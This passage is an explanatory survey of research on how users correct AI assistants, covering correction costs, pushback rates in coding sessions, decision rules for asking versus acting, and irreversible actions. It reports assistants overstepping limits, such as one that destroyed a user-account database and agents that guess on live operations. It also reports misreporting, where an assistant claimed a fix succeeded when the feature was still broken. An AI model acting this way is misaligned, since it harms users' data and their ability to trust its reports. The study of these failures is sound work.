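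Choi and colleagues then asked 15 people who had each written at least one academic paper in English to refine summaries of papers they knew well. Each person used chat messages, direct edits and a mixture of the two, in varying order. They rated direct editing above chat on all five questions, which covered satisfaction, fatigue and how faithfully the model applied their feedback, with the largest difference in fatigue. Several complaints about chat matched the failures in the puzzles: the model repeated mistakes participants had already corrected, changed parts they had not mentioned and undid edits they had accepted.

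Participants rated the mixture highest on every question. They liked chat for reorganising a summary, or when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it, and they preferred direct edits for details. The study was small and relied on participants' own ratings of one kind of task, but this division makes sense. The shop owner can easily replace a wrong word in her report herself, but she has to send a message to get a month of sales converted to local time, because she can't do that by editing the total.

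### When a correction round is worth its cost

A correction round can go wrong because the user is mistaken, because the model doesn't apply the correction, or because the revision spoils something else. Let u be the chance that the user's objection is right, a the chance that the model carries out a right correction, and y the chance that it yields to a mistaken one. If the revision also spoils an average of s other items, the expected change in the number of right items is

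ua − (1 − u)y − s

Suppose the owner objects to one of the 20 figures in a report, and the other 19 are correct. Her objections are right 90% of the time. The assistant makes 95% of the corrections she is right about and 20% of those she is wrong about. If it changes nothing else, the report gains an average of 0.84 correct figures. If rewriting the report gives each of the other 19 figures a 1% chance of becoming wrong, the average gain falls to 0.65. At 5%, the report ends up with slightly fewer correct figures than before, on average, even though the assistant probably fixed the figure she objected to.

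The value of a user's correction depends heavily on how specific it is. "This looks off" leaves the assistant to find the error, which is the step where models do worst. "The Los Angeles total leaves out sales after 4 p.m. on 31 January" identifies the wrong figure and points to the cause. Writing that sentence takes the user more time, and so does checking the other 19 figures in the new version. The assistant can spare her much of that checking by changing only the figures that her correction affects.

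## What correction costs users, and who does it in practice

The shop owner can ask for local time in one sentence, but writing that sentence is a small part of the work the correction requires of her. She has to notice that the assistant has finished or needs an answer, stop what she was doing, and remember what she asked for. Then she has to read the report, find the wrong figure, describe the problem, and check the next version.

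The simplest way to measure this burden is to count messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded programming sessions with new assistants and a simulated user, and lowers an assistant's score if it needs more messages than the real user sent. For example, if the real user sent three messages after the opening request and the simulated user sends five, an assistant that meets 80% of the user's goals scores only 53%. But this count gives "yes, go ahead" the same weight as a complaint that took the user twenty minutes of reading to write.

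### Getting back to the work and reading it

How much a user has to remember depends partly on how long she has waited. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding assistants on public projects, more than two-thirds of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. The median Claude Code turn, meaning its work in response to one message, took about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than a minute and a half. A user who is still looking at the screen has little to recall after such a short wait. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and by then she may be busy with other work.

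Session logs can't show how long users take to get back into their work, because a user who pauses before replying could be remembering what they were doing, reading, or having lunch. When Baumann and colleagues calculate session time, they leave out idle periods of more than two minutes, which excludes lunch breaks but also long spells of careful reading.

Checking an assistant's work can take a lot of reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. A typical session had about four such turns. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for ordinary prose, reading the output would take ten minutes per turn and 40 minutes per session. The users who seemed most expert at the task got the most output, about 3,200 words per message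 compared with 600 for novices, so the people who delegate the most work also have the most to check.

Few users probably read all the code an assistant writes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding assistants, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Among other approaches, 63% compared the output with the requirements and 56% looked through the changes, but only 38% relied on automated tests.

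*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second round 82% reported spending less time writing code. On average, they reported spending less time on every one of six tasks except reviewing. Other people also do some of the reviewing. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The survey's separate question about time saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so if an assistant saved its user an hour but took two from a colleague, the time-saved figure would not include the colleague's loss. All of these numbers are developers' own estimates.

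### Finding the error and describing it

Users may read the output and still miss the mistake. About half the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% found it hard to review changes that were large or spread over several files. Only 2% generally found reviewing unchallenging.

The best evidence on how long it takes to describe an error comes from a different task. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) had 136 people watch short video clips and check a one-sentence description of each, such as "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor". Half of the descriptions contained at least one error. One group only answered yes or no, a second marked the wrong words, a third typed replacements for them, and a fourth could rewrite the sentence freely.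 Each person had 30 minutes for up to 100 clips, so anyone who finished all 100 averaged 18 seconds or less per clip, including viewing time.

Marking the wrong words took about 1.5 standard deviations longer than answering yes or no. Typing replacements took 3.2 standard deviations longer than marking, and free rewriting took about as long as typing replacements. Shahriari and colleagues calculated these gaps from ranks, so the gaps can't be converted into seconds, but they suggest that supplying replacements adds more time than marking errors.

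The extra effort produced better feedback at first. The researchers scored each response by the share of details the person correctly kept, fixed or removed, with extra credit for accurate additions, and free rewriting scored highest overall. But in the last quarter of the session, the people who wrote freely sped up, and their scores fell below those of the people who marked or replaced words. A user who has to explain one error after another may likewise start writing shorter and vaguer complaints. The shop owner might keep up her effort for longer, though, because she has more at stake than a volunteer checking strangers' clips.

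Using a model to fill in what a user's quick "no" leaves out can introduce errors. Shahriari and colleagues had Llama 3 expand each kind of feedback into a full corrected sentence, then trained two video models on the results. Expanding the typed replacements raised the two models' accuracy by about 1 and 13 percentage points. Expanding the yes-or-no answers lowered it by about 2 and 39 points, because Llama 3 made up plausible details that were often wrong. The test used only ten clips, and training a model is different from correcting work during a session, but in both settings a bare "no" leaves out the right answer.

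### Checking the new version

After a revision, the user has to reread the work and search for errors again, because the fix may have failed or broken something else. Baumann and colleagues describe a session in which an assistant reported a successful fix and the developer replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. In another, the assistant kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite repeated corrections. After each failed attempt, the developer had to check the result and explain the problem again.

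Users sometimes have to correct an assistant because it changed work that was already right. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked why one slide in a presentation was in landscape format. The assistant treated the question as a complaint and changed the slides to 4:3. The developer then had to explain that the whole presentation was meant to be widescreen.

### How often developers correct coding assistants

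In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Developers interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they wrote themselves, and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Interruptions or pushback followed half of all prompts. Across all the assistants, the pushback rate was 74% for work on the visible parts of a website or app, where faults are often easy to see.

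Baumann and colleagues' 46% includes any message that resists or redirects the assistant, even "actually, let's do X instead" from a developer who has changed her mind, so it is not an error rate. They used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to label the messages, and it matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79% of a test sample. They also instructed the model to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases if a message contained words such as "wrong" or "undo".

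A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. Tang and colleagues counted only breakdowns with clear evidence in the conversation, and treated a series of complaints about the same problem as one episode. They found about five episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, many of which came from an early release of *SWE-chat*. They cite a pushback rate of 41% for that release. The pushback rate is closer to how often a developer has to steer the assistant, while the episode rate is closer to how often something has demonstrably gone wrong.

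Discarded code is another sign of wasted effort. In *SWE-chat*, 59% of the code the assistants wrote survived into the versions that developers saved to their projects. Developers deleted about 30%, and the assistants overwrote most of the rest, typically after a developer told them to redo something. Developers kept 65% of the code that assistants did not overwrite. Deleted code was not necessarily faulty, since a developer may ask for an experiment and then drop it. A manual check of 100 deletions found that in 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form.

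Survival was higher, at 65%, in sessions where the assistant wrote more than 99% of the saved code. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better work or less scrutiny. The security results favour less scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 saved lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but developers had accepted the code containing these flaws.

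### Why Anthropic's figures look different

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports a different pattern across 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Both Claude's clarifying questions and users' interruptions became more common as tasks became more complex, but the questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons, as grouped by Claude, follow.

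| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
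| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The two studies report roughly similar interruption rates. Anthropic's February study found interruptions in 5% of turns for new users and about 9% for experienced ones, compared with 3.5% to 5.2% in *SWE-chat*. Their results differ mostly on how often Claude asks questions.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as asking. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a list of options. If *SWE-chat* counts only such calls, it leaves out questions that Claude types at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic's list of stops includes requests for passwords, test results and approval. Only 48% of the stops, those to offer a choice between approaches or to clarify an unclear request, are plainly about what the user wants, so counting only those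 could cut Anthropic's rate by about half.

Plans are also hard to classify. Claude Code can present a plan before changing anything. In *SWE-chat*, this step made up 0.1% of the assistants' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. If a developer stops Claude at that moment to change the plan, one study could count it as an interruption by the user and another as a request for approval by Claude.

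The mix of tasks also matters, because the 3% in *SWE-chat* is an average over all turns, many of them short and simple, whereas Anthropic's comparison concerns complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found more questions in harder work. Assistants asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the developer wanted code written, restructured or connected, compared with 2.7% when the developer wanted an explanation or a test. Users also interrupted more often in the first kind of turn, so the two studies may reflect much the same pattern.

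Differences between the users are harder to assess. *SWE-chat* covers 589 people who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. Anthropic's sample covers Claude Code users in general, whose number doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Experienced users interrupt more, but interruption rates are similar in the two samples, so experience alone can't explain the gap in questions.

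The difference in dates probably explains little. Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026, and *SWE-chat*'s from January to September 2026. The rates in *SWE-chat* stayed fairly steady over those months, so a gradual decline in questions is unlikely to be the explanation, but a sudden change to the product early in the year could be. Settling this would require applying one definition to both sets of sessions, and only *SWE-chat* is public.

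Anthropic's higher rate of questions, even if it is right, doesn't show that assistants prevent most corrections by asking, because the February study did not count pushback after a finished turn. The study did find that the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that the burden on users can fall.

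Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, so they seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in. This saves them many small decisions but relies on them noticing when something goes wrong.

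### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang and colleagues examined more closely what goes wrong and who corrects it. About 28% of their 20,574 sessions came from the April release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not independent. They used GPT-5.4 to search each conversation for episodes where the developer objected to something the assistant had done. A second pass removed episodes that the quoted evidence did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

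In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. The developer had to rethink, explain or repeat something, but the project was unharmed. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to undo, such as a program that no longer ran. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an assistant that was supposed to set up passwordless login replaced the database of user accounts and destroyed the existing data, and its next changes would have deleted the database again. The boundaries between these levels are uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

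The causes give a rough idea of how many complaints a clarifying question could have prevented. The first two columns below come from the study, and the third is an inference from its definitions. The shares total more than 100% because some episodes had two causes.

| Cause | Share of episodes | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | Checking the work against the instruction |
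| Not clear from the conversation | 26.9% | Unknown |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 15.4% | A clarifying question |
| Acting before looking at the project | 11.1% | Reading the files first |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.5% | Stopping at the request, or asking permission |
| Losing track of earlier context | 4.3% | Rereading the conversation |
| Following a default despite a stated preference | 2.4% | Checking the work against the preference |

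Asking the developer a question would have been the obvious remedy in only about 15% of the episodes, or up to a quarter if we include those where the assistant should have asked permission to do more. In a larger group, the assistant did not follow an instruction the developer had already given, and asking her to repeat it would have added to her work. The experts agreed with GPT-5.4's choice of cause 72% of the time, so these shares are approximate, but the gap between the first and third rows is wide.

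The outcome was visible in only 9.33% of episodes (1,504). Of these, the assistant fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the assistant corrected itself in 2.99% (45 episodes). The other 90.67% of episodes may not have been failures, since developers tend to report a problem that persists and move on without comment when it is gone.

### Errors that never entered the sample

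Tang and colleagues counted an error only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so their sample excludes errors that the assistant fixed beforehand. The 2.99% is therefore not the share of all their errors that assistants correct themselves.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors, fixes 800 while it works, and delivers the other 200, and the developer objects to every one. If those 200 are resolved in the same proportions as the visible cases, the assistant fixes 183 after pushback, the developer fixes 11, and the assistant fixes six unprompted. A study of complaints would put self-correction at 3%, although the assistant had corrected 806 of its 1,000 errors without help. We can't determine from a sample of complaints whether the real share is high or low.

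Few self-corrections entered the sample. When a command was malformed and its outcome was visible, assistants fixed it without pushback about a fifth of the time, probably because the computer returned an error message straight away.

Other errors are missing because the developer never complained. She may not have noticed them, or she may have corrected the code by hand without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues expect small coding mistakes to go unreported more often than broken instructions, since a developer can fix a line of code herself but will usually object when an assistant ignores what she told it. Broken instructions may therefore make up a larger share of complaints than of errors.

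The same selection affects the finding that most errors led only to lost effort or trust. Some errors were harmless because a developer caught them in time, and damage that nobody noticed was not counted. Tang and colleagues warn that developers may catch fewer errors as they delegate longer tasks and watch less closely. Among episodes that caused damage, the damage reached beyond the project, for example to a live online service, in 7.8% of command-line cases, compared with 1.6% in code editors, where people tend to work alongside the assistant.

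### Users who give up

Correction also takes knowledge that some users don't have. Anthropic's study of expertise looked separately at sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 19% of these sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Only 4% of the novices' troubled sessions recovered to a confirmed success, compared with 15% of the experts'.

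This result is partly due to how expertise was measured. Claude rated each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so someone who corrects the assistant well will look more expert. But job titles mattered much less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a confirmed success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who has never programmed may notice that a script handles the end of the month wrongly, because she knows what the result should be.

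Users who give up may also be missing from the evidence about correction. *SWE-chat* does not capture a session if the developer abandons all the assistant's output. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these sessions added 10% to the total and counted as complete failures, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 66 out of 100. A user who leaves after one bad answer sends no pushback, so a low pushback rate can mean that the assistant did well, users missed its errors, or they gave up.

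## Choosing between acting, asking and waiting to be corrected

An assistant that isn't sure what a user wants can ask before it starts, or it can act on its best guess and rely on the user to object. To choose, it needs to estimate the *value of information*, which is how much it expects the result to improve if it learns the answer before acting. If the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said, the answer has no value, however uncertain the assistant was.

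For example, if the shop owner's Los Angeles shop closes at three in the afternoon and her New York shop at six, every January sale has the same date in local time and in UTC. The assistant may not know which she prefers, but her answer can't change the report. Asking would help only if the shops stayed open late enough for some sales to fall on the next day in UTC.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are made up. The shops stay open into the evening, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner wants days counted in local time and a 30% chance that she wants UTC. A report that counts days her way is worth 10 to her, and the other version is worth nothing. Answering a question subtracts 1 from her total, and a correction round subtracts 3, because she also has to find the error and explain it.

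If the assistant uses local time and she never corrects it, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks first, it will get the days right, and the value is 10 − 1 = 9. Her answer raises the expected value from 7 to 10, so the value of information is 3, well above the 1 subtracted for asking.

Acting on a guess looks better than asking if the user will correct a wrong report. She gets the full value of 10 in the 70% of cases where the guess is right and 10 − 3 = 7 in the other 30%, an average of 9.1. This is slightly more than the 9 from asking, because a question reduces the value every time and a correction does so only when the guess is wrong. If a correction round reduces the value by 5 instead of 3, the average falls to 8.5 and asking is better again.

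Self-revision can't raise the original 7 and could lower it, because only the owner knows which days she wants. If the assistant rechecked its reports and switched the time zone at random in one out of ten, it would correct 10% of the wrong reports and corrupt 10% of the right ones. Since 70% were right at first, the share of right reports would fall to 66%.

### When the user may miss the error

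The figure of 9.1 assumes that the owner notices every wrong report. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that she notices an error in what the assistant delivers. If d is 0.5, half of the wrong reports stay wrong, and acting is worth 7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 7 = 8.05. Asking, at 9, is then clearly better. With these values, acting is better only if she notices more than 95% of wrong reports.

People can miss half the errors in an answer even when the requirements it should meet are on the screen. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement that was displayed beside the answer. People who were asked no clarifying questions before getting the answers later said they had noticed 50% of these errors,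 but they had named only 38% in their requests for changes.

Whether people notice an error also depends on what kind it is. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that they had to open the source to find.

### The general rule

Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, V the value of a right result, q the cost of a question and k the cost of a correction round. If a wrong result is worth nothing, then

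value of acting = pV + (1 − p)d(V − k)

value of asking = V − q

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × ((1 − d)V + dk) > q

The left side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the average loss from a wrong guess. The owner loses the whole value of the report if she misses the error, but only the effort of a correction round if she catches it. In the example where d is 0.5, the average loss is 6.5, so the left side is 0.3 × 6.5 = 1.95, which is more than the loss of 1 from asking the question.

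The rule can also be written as a level of confidence below which the assistant should ask. The table keeps V at 10 and q at 1.

| Situation | Loss from a wrong guess | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| She notices every error, and a correction costs 3 | 3 | 67% |
| She notices every error, and a correction costs 5 | 5 | 80% |
| She notices half the errors, and a correction costs 3 | 6.5 | 85% |
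| She notices no errors | 10 | 90% |
| The action is irreversible, and a wrong one also does 100 of damage | 110 | 99% |

The rule assumes that the assistant fixes every error it notices, although models sometimes fail to apply a correction. It also assumes that the user always gives a usable answer to a question. If the user does so only 80% of the time, and the assistant otherwise uses its own guess, the left side of the rule falls to 80% of its value.

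Horvitz derived thresholds of this kind for LookOut. He assigned a value to each combination of what the system does and whether the user wants it done, then calculated the probabilities at which the best choice changes from doing nothing to asking, and from asking to acting. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the system can act with less certainty. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

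A single threshold for every task therefore works badly. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guessing game in which a model asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, worth 10. When each question took 0.05 points off the score, a model that calculated the value of each question kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. The researchers also varied the deduction and compared this method with the best of several simpler strategies, which they tuned separately for each deduction. These are the combined scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash after deductions.

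| Cost per question | Value of information | Best simpler strategy | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | Never ask | 0 |

The value-of-information method needed no tuning, whereas the best simpler strategy changed with the penalty for asking. But the method did worse than the best simpler strategy at the two highest penalties, and at 0.20 it did worse than never asking, so it must have overestimated the benefit of its questions. Poor calibration may be the reason, since the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well for diseases than for animals.

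### How REVOIR makes the choice

Dong and colleagues' method treats the assistant's action as final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for the possibility that the user will correct it. Their procedure, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), needs no extra training and uses a language model to estimate each quantity it needs. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes.

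1. The model lists five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It scores how well each fits the conversation and scales the scores to add up to 1, so that they serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve a user with each intent. The weighted average is the expected reward of answering now.
3. If the user can reply to the answer, the model predicts the correction that each possible user would send, updates its probabilities and estimates the reward of a second answer. It multiplies this reward, minus the cost of the correction, by the chance of receiving one and adds the result to the value of answering now.
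4. It writes five candidate questions. For each, it predicts the reply of each possible user, updates its probabilities and estimates the value of acting on them, then subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply.
5. If the best question is worth more than answering now, it asks that question and returns to the first step with the user's reply. Otherwise it answers.

In the third step, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent. With the shop owner's 70% and 30%, this is 30%, the same as the chance that the best guess is wrong, so REVOIR in effect uses a detection probability of 1. In the worked example, it would therefore value acting at 9.1 and deliver the report without asking, even if the owner noticed only half the errors and the true value was 8.05. Multiplying the chance of a correction by the detection probability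 would fix this, but someone would first have to measure that probability for that kind of work.

A common alternative is to ask until uncertainty falls below a set level. Researchers usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is highest when all the readings are equally likely and zero when one is certain. This method doesn't account for how much a question burdens the user, whether the answer would improve the result, or whether the user would correct a mistake later. An assistant using it would ask the shop owner about time zones even if her shops closed at three and six. The right level is also hard to set in advance. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, the best stopping point ranged from 0.25 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (certainty), depending on the model and whether the user could correct it.

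### Results on ambiguous questions

CondAmbigQA is a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and an answer for each. A language model played the user and rated the final answers from 0 to 1. The user knew which meaning was intended. In one version of the test, the conversation ended after the assistant's first answer, while in the other the user could send up to five corrections. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

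| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 + 1.2 | 0.569 |
| REVOIR, changed to reward certainty instead of good answers | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 + 1.5 | 0.556 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Prompt to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |

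The scores are close, so REVOIR's main advantage is that it demands less of the user. When corrections became possible, it asked fewer than half as many questions and its total demands on the user fell from 5.2 to 3.6, while the other interactive methods' totals rose. These figures come from a setting that let the assistant write long messages without penalty. At the strictest setting, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, so relying on corrections doesn't always reduce the demands on the user.

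When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini without giving it REVOIR's procedure, it asked fewer questions, and very few above the low setting. Its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

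Gemini also did well by covering several interpretations in one answer, which none of the methods was designed to do. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film, and answers like this scored higher than those from any interactive method. The rating did not penalise length, which favoured this approach, but it is often sensible. The shop owner's assistant could print both sets of totals, one for each time zone. If the time she spends reading the extra column lowers the report's value by 0.5, the report is worth 9.5, which is still more than she would get if the assistant asked or waited for a correction. Giving every version works for a few figures, but not for a long document or an action that the assistant can take only once.

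### Results on household tasks

In the second test, ADAPT, the assistant controls a simulated kitchen through text. It has to carry out tasks like making an omelette for a simulated user with preferences she hasn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of her preferences that the result satisfies. She can answer questions but can't correct the finished meal.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
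|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows every preference from the start | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before it started cooking. The other methods could ask as they went.

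The value-of-information rule explains only part of REVOIR's improvement. The versions in the table keep a separate probability for each preference. Versions that instead weighed complete sets of preferences scored only 33% to 36% without examples, no better than a model prompted to reason before acting. Both kinds used the same rule for deciding when to ask, so much of the improvement came from representing what the assistant knows about the user in a better way.

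### What the calculation leaves out

REVOIR estimates the value of each question as if the assistant would act right after the answer, so it can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the right layout for a report depends on whether two shops close their books on the same day, and each shop's manager knows only that shop's date. The assistant can't tell from one date whether the two match, so each question appears worthless on its own. An assistant using this estimate would ask neither question, although with both answers it could choose the right layout.

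It also needs a value for the user's time. In the CondAmbigQA test, a message carried no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty then rose until a message of twice that length cancelled out a perfect answer. In ADAPT, each question lowered the score by 0.0005, so 200 questions would have taken away only a tenth of a perfect score. Neither figure came from observing users. Studies of real users measure effort in minutes and messages, and a developer would still have to decide how much of the report's value a minute of the owner's attention is worth. Dong and colleagues deduct the same amount for every question, though a user may well find the tenth more tiresome than the first.

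Another weakness is that REVOIR's tests use simulated users. To check the simulator, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulator rejected, so real users may send fewer corrections than the simulated ones. The researchers also told these people exactly what the user meant, so the comparison doesn't show how often an ordinary user would notice a wrong answer.

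The simulated users were also unusually cooperative. In another test, they instead brushed off a fifth of the assistant's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR was given no advance information about this, but it still matched or nearly matched the best scores of the other methods.

### Tests with real users

Real users who answer questions may check the result less carefully. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and their answers shaped the recommendation. They felt better understood and asked for fewer changes to suit their taste. However, they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the other participants, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%.

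Part of that last difference arose because the people who answered no questions received recommendations that ignored their preferences, which gave them an additional reason to ask for changes. People who answered questions also said they noticed a smaller share of the errors, 40% instead of 50%, but this difference could be due to chance.

Participants who answered questions named 37% of the errors overall on topics the assistant had not asked about, but only 23% of those on topics it had. For example, a participant might say that she wants to install the lock herself, and the assistant might recommend one that she can install but that would arrive a week too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that seeing her preference respected may make that part of the decision feel settled. They recommend that assistants themselves check passages on such topics more thoroughly.

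A question can therefore make the user less likely to notice any remaining errors. Suppose one sales report in five contains a separate error that would make it worthless, and asking about time zones reduces the owner's chance of noticing it from 50% to 40%. This lowers the expected value of asking by 0.2 × 0.1 × 7 = 0.14. The reduction is too small to change the choice in the worked example, where asking beats acting by 0.95 when she notices half the errors, but it could change the choice in a closer case. The experiment can't show whether asking or acting gives the better final result, because participants who requested changes never received a revised answer.

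Users don't necessarily object to being asked. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) had 33 people with programming experience work with several assistants on software problems. One assistant was trained to ask questions and did so in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for the others. Participants rated the number of questions about right 79% of the time. Some complained that its questions were generic, or that it kept returning to the same point when they couldn't supply a detail. The paper attributes the higher satisfaction with this assistant mainly to better interaction, not better problem-solving.

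A user may also have no answer yet. The worked example assumes the owner knows which time zone she wants, but someone starting a poem often hasn't decided what it should be like. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) tested a model trained for this situation in a study of 75 people writing stories, poems or personal essays. Of those who used it, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with special instructions. They also spent less time on the task. For such users, a rough draft may be more informative than a question, because it gives them something to react to.

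### Irreversible actions

Waiting for a correction makes sense only if the correction can still repair the result. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a user can simply discard a wrong answer in a chat, whereas the effects of an action persist, and an early irreversible step can limit every later correction. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly notes that a system can always return an assistant's context to an earlier state, but can only sometimes do the same for the outside world. For example, if the assistant deletes the only copy of the owner's sales records, she can't restore them even if she notices straight away.

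The detection probability then drops out of the general rule, and the loss from a wrong guess is the whole value of the result plus any damage. The last row of the table of thresholds is an example, where the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

Some systems use a simpler rule based on the type of action. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an assistant that works with websites and files, labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. It asks for approval before uploading a file, scrolls a page without asking, and has a language model judge cases in between, such as clicking a button. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes five classes of action and, by default, asking before any action in the three least recoverable. It also warns that a system should consider severity as well as reversibility, because an action that someone can later make up for may still hurt people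 in the meantime.

Coding assistants often do the opposite of what the rule recommends. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of assistant and model on 69 tasks in running software systems, with instructions that left out important details. The assistants tended to guess when the target was unclear and were hardly more careful when a mistake would have affected more of the system. They overstepped most often on live operations, which are the hardest to undo.

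Newer models do better when the ambiguity is visible to them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested requests such as one to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. Cancelling was irreversible, and nothing in the request showed which reservation the user meant. The table shows how often models went ahead anyway.

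| What the search returned | Earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the search counted the second reservation, the newest models always opened it and then cancelled neither one. But when the search gave no sign of a second reservation, they almost always went ahead and cancelled. Zhao and colleagues prove that no assistant can do better in that situation without asking. If an assistant sees the same information whether one record matches or two, it will act equally often in both cases before its first question.

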